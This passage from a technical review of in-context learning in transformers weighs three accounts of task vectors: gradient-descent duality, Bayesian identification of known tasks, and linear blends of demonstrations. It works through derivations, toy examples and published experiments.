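The last row matters most for the comparison with training because repeating every example in a batch doubles the summed gradient but leaves the softmax attention average unchanged.

Softmax also makes the query's tokens compete with the demonstrations for weight. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) gives the exact split for one head:

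$$a = \frac{Z_Q\,a_Q + Z_D\,a_D}{Z_Q + Z_D}.$$

Here $a_Q$ and $a_D$ are the outputs of attention to the query's tokens alone and to the demonstrations alone, and $Z_Q$ and $Z_D$ are the sums of the exponentiated scores in each group. If we add a query token with key $(0,0)$ and value $(4,0)$ to the example, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ in the linear form is still zero and the output is still $(1,0)$. With softmax, the new token gets 21% of the weight and the output moves to about $(1.42, 0.42)$. The demonstrations' share of the weight, $Z_D/(Z_Q+Z_D)$, also depends on the query, and is 0.79 for the query vector $(1,0)$ and 0.89 for $(2,0)$. The demonstrations therefore don't just add a fixed update to what the model would have computed without them.

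Another problem arises above the first layer, with or without the softmax, because the hidden states of the query's tokens already contain information from the demonstrations. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* points out for $a_Q$ that the query part of a head's output need not equal the head's output in a separate run without demonstrations. The same is true of $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q$, so "zero-shot" describes it accurately only in the first layer.

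Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, repair the derivation without dropping the softmax. They use a function $\phi$ that maps each vector to a longer one such that $\exp(k\cdot q) = \phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$. The head's output then becomes

$$a = \frac1D\Big(\sum_{\text{query}} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^T + \sum_{\text{demos}} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^T\Big)\phi(q),$$

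which is a sum of outer products again, with $\phi(k)$ in place of $k$. They prove that one softmax attention layer gives the same output as a linear model on $\phi(q)$ after one gradient step. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates this as an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent.

Ren and Liu call $D$, the sum of all the exponentiated scores, a constant, but it changes with the query. In the original two-token example it is 3.72 for $(1,0)$ and 8.39 for $(2,0)$. Since $D$ divides both the initial weights and the update, each query gets its own "trained" matrix. The division could be done after the matrix is applied, but then the model is no longer a linear layer. The equivalence is therefore exact for only one query at a time, and the trained matrix can't be reused across queries, which was the appeal of the linear version.

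### The state vector

Li and colleagues go on to a hypothesis about the whole model. They propose that the first $L$ layers process the demonstrations one after another and leave the result in the attention outputs at the arrow, which the later layers use to carry out the task. They therefore define the state vector as these outputs joined end to end:

$$\mathcal V_N^L = a^1 \,\Vert\, a^2 \,\Vert \cdots \Vert\, a^L,$$

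where $a^\ell$ is the attention output of layer $\ell$ at the last arrow, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\Vert$ means concatenation. In Llama-2-7B each $a^\ell$ has 4,096 numbers, so with $L = 14$ the state vector has 57,344. Li and colleagues choose $L$ for each task by its accuracy on a development set.

The vector consists of the last arrow's attention outputs in the first $L$ layers, saved from a run with demonstrations and a dummy query. In a new run with the real query, these saved outputs replace the last arrow's attention outputs in the same layers. The arrow then receives nothing from the new prompt's other tokens until layer $L+1$, where it can first read the real query.

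An unmodified state vector has exactly the same effect as the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. In both runs, the arrow starts from the vector that the model stores for the token "→". (Llama-2 and GPT-J account for position inside attention, so the arrow's place in the prompt doesn't change this starting vector.) Layer 1 adds an attention output, which is now the saved one, and a feed-forward output, which depends only on the arrow's own state and the attention output. The arrow's hidden state after layer 1 is therefore the same as in the extraction run. The same reasoning applies to each later layer up to layer $L$, where the hidden state equals the task vector. Li and colleagues note this equivalence themselves. Because of it, any gain in accuracy over the task vector must come from what they do to the state vector after extracting it.

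The equivalence holds for the first token of the answer, which is what the main experiments score. With a longer answer, later tokens could also attend to the arrow's states in the lower layers. The state vector changes those states, but a patch at layer $L$ alone does not.

The state vector's 57,344 numbers therefore give the later layers no more information than the task vector's 4,096. Keeping the layers separate matters only when someone changes the vector, for example by averaging it over several runs. The feed-forward parts are nonlinear, so averaging the runs' attention outputs layer by layer does not give the average of their final hidden states.

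### A matrix and its output

The derivation ends with $a \approx (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{GD}})\,q$, where the matrix in brackets is the trained object and the attention output $a$ is the result of applying that matrix to one input, $q$. Li and colleagues conclude that $a$ itself can count as trained parameters, but this ignores the multiplication by $q$.

The example matrix, with 1 and 2 on its diagonal, maps $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$. Someone who saved only the first output could not work out the second, since infinitely many matrices map $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$. For a single head in Llama-2-7B, the matrix has 16,384 entries and the output has 128.

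The extracted vector might still be a parameter in the weaker sense of Hendel and colleagues, because it sets the task for the layers above. The patching experiments support that claim, but the algebra does not, since it describes only what happens inside the first $L$ layers.

A defender could reply that $q$ hardly varies. In the first layer, the arrow's query vector comes only from the token "→", so it is identical in every prompt except for the effect of position. If it stayed about the same in later layers, $\Delta W q$ would be nearly the same for every query input, and saving that product would lose little. The saved vector would then act like a bias set by the demonstrations.

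One of Li and colleagues' own measurements is evidence against this. On three tasks in Llama-2, they extracted vectors with 100 different sets of demonstrations or 100 different dummy queries, and accuracy varied more with the dummy query than with the demonstrations. Trained parameters should depend on the training data, not on an input that the trained model later receives. This doesn't prove that $q$ is responsible, because the dummy query also enters through $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$. It is also unsurprising that the demonstrations made less difference, since every set taught the same task. Still, the dummy query is an arbitrary stand-in word, and the size of its effect makes it hard to treat the vector as trained by the demonstrations alone.

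### Errors without a loss

*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) states explicitly that a linear-attention memory reproduces ordinary gradient descent only if its stored values are the negative output gradients times the step size. In a transformer, the values are $W_V x'_i$, a fixed matrix times a hidden state. Li and colleagues write $W_V x'_i \approx e_i$ but don't name a loss whose gradient this would be. Ren and Liu had already raised the same objection to Dai and colleagues' comparison, calling it "more of a formal resemblance" because it specifies neither the loss nor the training data.

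It is always possible to supply a loss after the fact. For any vectors $v_i$ and $k_i$ whatsoever, take

$$\mathcal L(W) = -\sum_i v_i\cdot(W k_i).$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to $W$ is $-\sum_i v_i k_i^T$, so one gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta = 1$ adds $\sum_i v_i k_i^T$ to $W$. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) derives the linear attention update this way. Ren and Liu's loss has the same form, but with $\phi(k_i)$ in place of $k_i$ and a scaling factor in front.

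Because this works for every list of vectors, it gives no information about the particular vectors in a language model. If the second value in the example were $(0,-50)$, the resulting matrix would still count as a gradient step. Irie and colleagues' general proposition covers any matrix built as a sum of outer products, and gradient descent is a corollary for the case where the vectors are errors. Other processes produce the same sum. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes it as the writing rule of Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory, which stores a value under a key without computing an error.

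The linear loss is also an odd thing to minimise. Its gradient with respect to an output is $-v_i$ however good that output already is, so a layer that returns $v_i$ perfectly gets the same push as one that returns nonsense. It has no minimum either. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) calls it an "unbounded correlation objective", and Ren and Liu acknowledge that the weights could grow to infinity. A squared-error loss leads to a different update, the delta rule, in which the error is the difference between the target and the current output:

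$$\Delta W = \beta\,(v_i - W k_i)\,k_i^T.$$

Suppose the layer in the example sees its two training pairs a second time. With $\beta = 1$, the delta rule leaves the matrix unchanged because it already maps each key to its value. Gradient descent on the linear loss adds the same update again, so the diagonal entries 1 and 2 become 2 and 4.

The two rules agree when the weights start at zero, because the current output is then zero and the first error under the delta rule is $v_i$. The example with $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} = 0$ is therefore a gradient step on a squared error, with the values as targets. The analogy is strongest in this case. In general $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is not zero, and the errors would have to be $v_i - W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}k_i$. The model computes $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ from the query tokens, which the demonstration tokens cannot attend to, so the demonstrations' values cannot contain this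 correction. Adding $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}k_i$ to each target would make the update a gradient step on a squared error again, but the targets would then change with every new query.

The training pairs don't correspond to the demonstrations either. The sum runs over tokens, so "hot → cold" contributes separate terms for "hot", "→" and "cold", each pairing a token's key with the same token's value. No term has "hot" as its input and "cold" as its target. In later layers the hidden state at "cold" may well contain information about "hot", but the derivation doesn't explain how it gets there. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) avoids both gaps by choosing the weights of a linear attention layer so that the layer performs one gradient step on a mean squared error. Ren and Liu point out that this requires tokens that each contain an input and its label.

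Finally, the model computes $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ anew for each prompt, so it is not a weight matrix that anyone could fine-tune. Fine-tuning would change $W_K$ and $W_V$. Ren and Liu accordingly link attention to gradient descent on a separate "dual model" and distinguish this from fine-tuning the language model itself.

### The analogy as a source of methods

The best reply to these objections is that nobody offered the linear derivation as a proof. Dai et al. and Li et al. both say they drop the softmax for a qualitative analysis, and Dai et al. add that the real attention mechanism may be more complex. Li et al. concede in their limitations section that the definition of the state vector depends on specific assumptions and "lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation". On this view, the analogy is useful if it suggests methods that work.

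It has suggested several. Gradient descent often uses momentum, which adds a decaying average of earlier gradients to each step. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to attention values by adding a decaying sum of earlier ones to the usual output:

$$\mathrm{MoAttn}(q_t) = \mathrm{Attn}(q_t) + \sum_{i<t}\mu^{\,t-i}\,v_i, \qquad 0<\mu<1.$$

They report better results than with ordinary attention. *Batch-ICL* (2024) starts from the same dual form and proposes in-context learning that does not depend on the order of the demonstrations, just as a batch gradient does not depend on the order of its examples. Li and colleagues average the state vectors from several arrows in a prompt. They also treat the differences between neighbouring state vectors as gradients and apply momentum to them.

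A method can work for reasons unrelated to the analogy behind it. Dai and colleagues note that their momentum term makes attention favour recent tokens, which earlier work found helpful in language modelling. Averaging reduces the noise in almost any estimate. The differences between neighbouring state vectors are also only loosely like gradients, because $q$ and $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ change from one arrow to the next along with the demonstrations.

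The case would be more convincing if the analogy also predicted which methods work, but its record is mixed. Ren and Liu tried to fix their unbounded loss by translating a standard penalty on large weights into a change to the attention layer. In a small model trained on linear regression, the penalty led to a worse result and reversing its sign made training faster, contrary to what they had intended. Li and colleagues replaced momentum with Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, three standard optimisers for neural networks, and the state vector lost most of its accuracy. They take this as a sign that the state vector differs from parameters updated by gradient descent, though they did not search all the settings of these optimisers.

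## The case that the vector identifies a task the model already knows

GPT-J and Llama-2 saw many antonyms in pretraining, so a demonstration such as "hot → cold" may teach them nothing about antonyms and only indicate that the next answer should be one. On this view, the vector carries that indication, and the skill of producing antonyms is in the pretrained weights. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 likewise learned to translate during pretraining, not from the demonstrations.

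This account doesn't require the model to compute a loss or back-propagate an error, so it avoids the weakest part of the gradient account. Its proponents instead have to explain how a model can infer the task from a few examples, and what happens when the task is new.

### Inferring the task from the examples

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the first explanation of this kind came from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every document in the training text has a hidden concept. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads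 to "Polish". As a formula,

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The factor $p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$ is the posterior probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. If there are finitely many tasks, the integral is a sum.

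Suppose a model has learned only two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city, with prior probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. On either task, it gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and, when the two tasks have different answers, the other task's answer with probability 0.05. The query is "Australia →".

| Demonstrations so far | Posterior of "capital" | Probability of "Canberra" |
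|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| France → Paris | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| and Turkey → Ankara | 0.885 | 0.802 |
| and Brazil → Brasília | 0.993 | 0.894 |

Paris is the right answer for both tasks, so the French example doesn't change the odds between them. The Turkish example multiplies the odds in favor of "capital" by eighteen, because "Ankara" is eighteen times as probable under that task as under "largest city". More demonstrations cannot raise the probability of "Canberra" above 0.9, because the model names capitals correctly with at most that probability.

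Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the posterior settles on the right concept in a similar way. Prompts complicate this because they don't look like documents. In a biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". The theorem requires each demonstration to provide more information about the concept than this mismatch obscures. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training text exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training text.

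Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, learned in context. A standard LSTM has no attention, so it has no keys and values whose outer products could count as a weight update. Its in-context learning therefore can't depend on the dual form of attention, though large transformers may work differently.

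Pretrained models are not exact Bayesian learners, either. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average when it adds examples it generated itself. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this condition, called the martingale property. It tests separately for each task whether a model's predictions fit Bayesian inference. The formula is therefore at best an approximation for models such as Llama-2.

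### Random labels

If demonstrations only identify the task, they might still do so when their answers are wrong, because the inputs, the set of possible answers and the format also indicate the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models, including GPT-J and GPT-3. They obtained predictions from each model in two ways. With sixteen demonstrations, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly every set-up. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

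Other changes lowered scores more. In several set-ups, scores fell by 3–16 points when the inputs came from an unrelated body of text. When the models had to predict the label directly, scores were 5–16 points lower with random English words as labels than with labels chosen at random from the real ones.

The answers in a prompt do matter, although many readers took these 2022 results to mean that they hardly do. Even in the 2022 results, GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong. Min and colleagues also note that GPT-J and two other models, when predicting labels directly, did not significantly beat guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all datasets when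 the demonstrations resembled the query.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the task. A film review followed by "positive" or "negative" shows what the task is even if the label is wrong, but nothing in a mismatched pair like "hot → small" suggests antonyms. When Todd and colleagues shuffled the outputs in the prompt, GPT-J lost most of its correct answers on such word tasks.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition from task learning, and the distinction explains much of this disagreement. Task recognition means using the demonstrations to find a known task, which does not require correct labels. Task learning means picking up a mapping from inputs to labels that did not occur in pretraining. Across GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave non-trivial accuracy, but it did not improve with larger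 models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it kept improving with more demonstrations. Random labels may have reduced accuracy so little in the 2022 experiments partly because the models of the time did little besides task recognition.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through pretraining and found that they compete. Stronger competition went with worse in-context learning overall. All of this evidence is about behaviour, so it doesn't show which of the two abilities a task vector carries.

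### Reading the posterior from a vector

Nobody has a list of the tasks that Llama-2 learned in pretraining, so nobody can calculate the posterior that its vectors should contain. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoid this problem by training small two-layer transformers on a known set of tasks. Each task is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A chain with ten possible states can be written as a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities.

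A network can predict the next state of a new sequence in two ways. It can identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's transition table, stored in its weights. Or it can estimate a table by counting the transitions in the sequence. The second method needs a longer sequence to predict well, but it is the only one that works for a chain outside the training set.

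When $K$ was small, the networks ended up identifying the chain. Gibson and colleagues traced how. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward part $\psi$ combines the average with the current state to give the predicted probabilities:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

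The average $\varphi_n$ behaves like a task vector. If $\varphi_n$ from a sequence of chain B replaces the one in a run on chain A, the network predicts the next state with B's transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read the posterior over the stored chains and the transition statistics of the sequence from $\varphi_n$. The results suggest that the vector encodes the posterior. This is the most direct evidence for the identification account, because one would expect the vector to encode the transition statistics if it held parameters fitted to the examples.

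Lack of space isn't the only reason these networks rely on stored chains. Their hidden states have 64 numbers, too few to store an arbitrary table of 100 numbers, but a simplified model with room for the whole table also relied on stored chains when $K$ was small.

With more than about 94 chains, the networks instead learned to count transitions first, using an induction head, a mechanism in which attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. With further training, they went back to identifying stored chains. This happened only up to an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains, beyond which the networks could apparently no longer store enough of them.

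When the simplified model, which can't form an induction head, was trained on very many chains and $\varphi_n was large enough, the same circuit began to generalise to new chains, with $\psi$ reading transition statistics from the average. So the average that later layers decode can either identify a task or contain fitted statistics, depending on the training data. Patching would transfer the task in both cases. It isn't clear which case a language model resembles, because its pretraining text contains far more tasks than these experiments but also lets it store far more.

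### Retrieval and generalisation in the same model

A model may also do both. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on three kinds of data: rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. They define a task's vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state for that task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. With three training tasks, the hidden states in most layers were close to

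$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average at position $t$, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to one. As the context grew, these weights closely followed the true posterior, which can be calculated here. When the experimenters set the weights to random values, the networks' outputs moved towards the corresponding mixture of the three tasks' predictions.

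Yan and colleagues then mixed three common tasks, which made up 90% of the training data, with a growing number of rare ones. With enough rare tasks, the networks could also handle tasks absent from training, and on those tasks the hidden states were almost orthogonal to the task vectors. To test whether this geometry matters, they suppressed either the directions of the task vectors or a small set of directions orthogonal to them. The table shows what share of the context's benefit each suppression removed. Values above 100% mean the network did worse than it would have without the context.

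| Data | Task-vector directions, common tasks | Task-vector directions, unseen tasks | Orthogonal directions, common tasks | Orthogonal directions, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

In these networks, then, recognition and learning use largely separate parts of the hidden state, and the task vectors serve recognition.

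The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues tested 12 of them on Todd and colleagues' word tasks and on unnatural variants of them. In all but one model, hidden states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the task's vector as demonstrations accumulated, but hidden states for the variants stayed nearly orthogonal to the vectors. However, two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models. They also give an example where task vectors don't exist. When small transformers had to track long strings of matching brackets, the hidden state depended on the whole history of brackets and never settled into a summary of the task.

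### Concept subspaces

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, intervened on a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, and ran each query after twelve consistent demonstrations and again after corrupted ones, for example with shuffled labels. In the last token's hidden state at layer 30, they identified the 73 directions, out of 4,096, that vary most closely with the target outputs. Copying only these 73 from the consistent run into the corrupted one raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, compared with 66.0% for consistent demonstrations. Copying the other 4,023 had no effect.

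Swapping the directions between relations made the model answer for the other relation in 58.8% of cases, while random directions and directions from unrelated tasks had almost no effect. Tang and colleagues conclude that a small task-aligned subspace accounts for most of what patching can recover.

This subspace may not carry the task. Layer 30 is almost at the top of the model, both runs contain the same query, and the method selects directions by their relation to the targets, so the hidden state may already contain "Canberra" at that point. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem with a dummy query. The function vectors of Todd and colleagues also lost their effect well before the last layers.

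The same paper also analyzes mathematically linear regression problems that differ only along a few directions. If the coordinates along these directions and the noise are both normally distributed, the mean of the Bayesian posterior equals the ridge regression estimate, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent can compute that fit. So when tasks form a continuum, identifying the task and fitting parameters to the examples can give the same answer. The two accounts differ when the known tasks are separate, such as naming capitals and giving antonyms.

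### Several tasks at once

If a model holds a posterior over tasks, a prompt that fits several tasks should leave more than one of them with substantial probability. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed demonstrations of several tasks in one prompt and found that GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B gave substantial probability to the answers for at least two of them. One prompt contained addition problems, with equal numbers answered in digits, English, French and Spanish. For "91 + 83 →", Llama-3 assigned probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, respectively, to the correct answer in those four forms. They call this task superposition. It disappears once the model has written the first token, and the rest of the answer tends to follow a single task.

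Xiong and colleagues describe the probability of an output as a sum over tasks of $P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\,P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$, which is Xie and colleagues' formula for a finite list of tasks. Task vectors partly fit this formula. In Llama-3 8B, when a prompt mixed demonstrations of different tasks, its task vector lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, at a point that reflected each task's share of the demonstrations. Patching in a weighted average of two task vectors made the model give probability to both answers, but the patched model also gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than it did with a real mixed prompt.

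One experiment counts against reading these weights as a posterior, though. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on prompts that each contained one task, then tested it on mixtures of two. Its output probabilities roughly followed the proportions of the demonstrations. A model that assumes one task per prompt should not behave like this. In the example with capitals and largest cities, twelve informative demonstrations of capitals and eight of largest cities would give such a model odds of about 45,000 to 1 for capitals, not 60% to 40%. The GPT-2 had never seen a mixture in training, which makes the result harder to explain by adding mixtures to a Bayesian model's list of known tasks. Averaging a contribution from each demonstration explains the proportions more simply.

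Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer could produce superposition. In their construction, the network applies every known task to every demonstration, checks which task reproduces the given answer, and averages the results. The network computes an error, the distance between a task's answer and the demonstrated one, but uses it only to choose among fixed tasks. Finding an error signal inside a language model would therefore not be enough to show that the model does gradient descent.

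### One task, several vectors

An identifier for "antonym" should be the same whether the prompt uses word pairs or multiple choice, but function vectors change with the format. Opiełka and colleagues built more abstract vectors from other attention heads, which they call "concept vectors". They ranked the heads by how closely the similarity between each head's outputs, across 1,050 prompts, followed the concept rather than the format.

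In Llama 3.1 70B, only six of the top 100 heads by this measure were also among the top 100 by causal effect. Patching from one format into another still identified the function-vector heads, so the small overlap is not just a result of the usual tests staying within one format. The format component is also not always specific, since function vectors from Spanish word pairs pushed the larger models towards French words almost as strongly as those from French word pairs.

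These results are awkward for the identification account because the concept vectors, which look most like identifiers, can only strengthen a task that the prompt already contains. The function vectors can start a task, but they carry the format along with it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect the task for the function-vector heads to execute, or that they may be a backup circuit that ordinary prompts don't need. They did not test either idea.

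One can still hold that the vector identifies a task the model already knows by defining tasks more narrowly, so that "antonyms as word pairs" and "antonyms as multiple choice" count as different tasks. Opiełka and colleagues propose that a function vector depends on both the function and the format. This is plausible, but saying that a vector identifies a task means less as the tasks become narrower.

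### Tasks absent from pretraining

The main objection is that models also learn mappings they can't have encountered before, and a posterior over stored tasks gives no probability to a task that isn't stored. Pan and colleagues found such learning in pretrained language models. In separate studies by Gibson and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, small networks could predict sequences from processes that were not in their training data.

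Defenders can answer that the stored tasks are broader than they look. A model that has learned to rearrange letters in general might treat "gaot → goat" as one case of that skill. This may well be true of many tasks that seem new. But if any mapping a model picks up counts as one it already knew, no experimental result could contradict the account.

A better reply is to limit the claim to the vector. Yan and colleagues' small networks do learn new tasks, but mostly outside the directions of their task vectors. The best-known task vectors are for tasks that pretraining covers thoroughly, such as antonyms, translations and capitals. Those vectors could therefore identify known tasks even if identification doesn't explain in-context learning as a whole. Even this narrower claim does not always hold, since in the simplified Markov model the vector itself came to carry statistics of new chains.

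The identification account and the gradient account also imply different results on ordinary tasks. If demonstrations only select a skill, accuracy should level off once the task is clear. Min and colleagues saw little gain beyond eight demonstrations, but Pan and colleagues found that task learning kept improving with more demonstrations, as expected if the examples trained something.

A sharper test would be to include one wrong demonstration, such as "Japan → Kyoto", in a prompt about capitals. If the vector identifies a task, this error is slight evidence against "capital" and should affect the answer for Peru about as much as the answer for Japan. In the gradient account, the example adds $e\,(x\cdot q)$ to the output, so its effect should be large for Japan and small for inputs unlike Japan. The finding that random labels do more harm when demonstrations resemble the query fits the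 gradient account better, but attention could also copy a label directly from a similar example, without any vector. To separate these possibilities, one could extract the vector from the prompt with the error, using a dummy query, and patch it into runs on "Japan →" and "Peru →" alone. If the vector identifies a task, the model should still answer "Tokyo" for Japan.

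## The case that the vector is a weighted blend of the examples

Attention builds a vector by adding up vectors from other tokens, so a task vector might be little more than a mixture of the demonstrations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a specific version of this idea, the Linear Combination Conjecture, which holds that an injected task vector works as a single demonstration that the model forms by linearly combining the original ones. For the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", the vector would contain a blend of the three inputs and a blend of the three outputs, and the later layers would use it like one more antonym pair.

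The conjecture covers both how the model forms the vector and how the later layers use it. The evidence about how the vector is formed is stronger.

### Why a blend of examples can be an example

In a linear task, any blend of correct examples is itself a correct example. If $y_i = Wx_i$ for every demonstration, then for any weights $\beta_i$

$$\sum_i \beta_i y_i = W\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big).$$

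Suppose $W$ maps $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. An equal blend of these two examples has input $(0.5, 0.5)$ and output $(0.5, 1)$, and $W$ maps that input to that output. A learner that starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on the blend, with a learning rate of 1, outputs $(0.5, 1)$ times the dot product of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the query $q$. For $q = (1,1)$ the output is $(0.5, 1)$, which has the right direction but half the right length. For $q = (1,0)$ it is $(0.25, 0.5)$, far from the correct $(0,2)$, because a step on the single blended example gives only a rank-one matrix.

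Blending would work for antonyms only if a roughly linear map takes the model's vectors for "hot", "up" and "day" to those for their opposites, and it is not obvious that such a map exists.

### A linear transformer on triplets

Dong and colleagues derive the conjecture for small transformers whose attention has no softmax. For each prompt they draw a random matrix $W$ and random inputs $x_i$, and compute the outputs $y_i = Wx_i$. The network has to predict the output for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. To imitate "hot → cold", each demonstration takes up three tokens:

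$$\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0\\y_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top half of each vector is for inputs and the bottom half is for outputs. The arrow between each input and its output starts as zero. The prompt ends with $x_{\text{test}}$, an arrow and a blank token where the network writes its answer.

The first layer uses the tokens' positions to add the input and output of each demonstration together. Because they occupy different halves, the sum is the joined pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and no information is lost. The layer also copies $x_{\text{test}}$ to the blank token. At the $j$-th arrow, it writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations,

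$$z_j = \begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\sum_i \beta_{ij}\,x_i\\[2pt] \alpha_2\sum_i \beta_{ij}\,y_i\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. This sum is the model's task vector.

The later layers run GD++, a variant of gradient descent from *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Each layer changes the output half of token $j$ as follows:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \lambda\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j).$$

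The sum, including $\lambda$, is what a linear model would predict for $x_j$ after one gradient step from zero weights. Subtracting it from the target leaves the error that remains after that step. At the last token, the output half starts at zero, so the negative of the prediction accumulates there. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this the "transformed target" view and describes it as unnatural, because ordinary training changes the weights, not the targets. GD++ converges faster by also changing the inputs, using the same formula with $x$ in place of $y$.

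In these later layers, the arrow's blend enters the sums like any other demonstration. A network with $L$ layers thus uses one layer to join the pairs and $L-1$ for gradient descent. Dong and colleagues' trained networks performed consistently with this division. Two- and three-layer networks given triplets did slightly worse than networks of the same depth given ready-joined pairs, but better than networks given ready-joined pairs with one layer fewer.

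### What the theorems assume

Dong and colleagues restrict the weight matrices in advance, so that inputs, outputs and positions cannot mix freely. They give every position its own code and draw inputs and tasks from matching normal distributions. Their attention also runs in both directions, so an arrow can attend to demonstrations that come after it, which is impossible in Llama-2 and GPT-J. They relax two other simplifications but keep the linear attention and the linear task. If inputs and outputs start in the same half, the first layer can separate them, and a second attention head can replace the blank token.

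The main theorem shows only that the restricted family contains settings where the gradient of the training loss comes arbitrarily close to zero. This doesn't prove that task vectors must appear, even in this model, because the family includes networks with every $\beta_{ij}$ equal to zero, which don't blend the examples. A near-zero gradient also doesn't mean that the loss is at its lowest or that training will reach those settings.

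Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the blends, though produced by training, don't directly improve the network's predictions, since it does equally well on prompts without arrows. They suggest that the blends act as backups. If training randomly deletes tokens (dropout), a blend at an arrow preserves some information from a deleted demonstration. Under dropout, the best weights spread more evenly over the demonstrations. With attention that only reads backwards, they also decline from the latest demonstration to the earliest. When Dong and colleagues perturbed one demonstration at a time in a language model's prompt, the changes in the task vector followed this predicted decline. Developers don't always train language models with dropout. The researchers expect position codes and normalisation to have a similar effect, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

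### One vector against one demonstration

To test how the vector is used, Dong and colleagues ran their trained networks on prompts with 5 to 30 demonstrations and took the last arrow's state after the first layer. They then inserted this vector into a prompt containing only $x_{\text{test}}$. The vector performed about as well as one ordinary demonstration, as the conjecture predicts.

This test is easier than it sounds. Dong and colleagues used only tasks of the form $W = w_1w_2^T$, for which every output lies along $w_1$, and they scaled outputs to unit length before scoring them. One example is enough to find that direction, so only the sign is left to predict. The blend also unsurprisingly did no better than one demonstration. A fixed weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs is itself normally distributed, so once scaled, a blend of thirty inputs is statistically like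 a single input.

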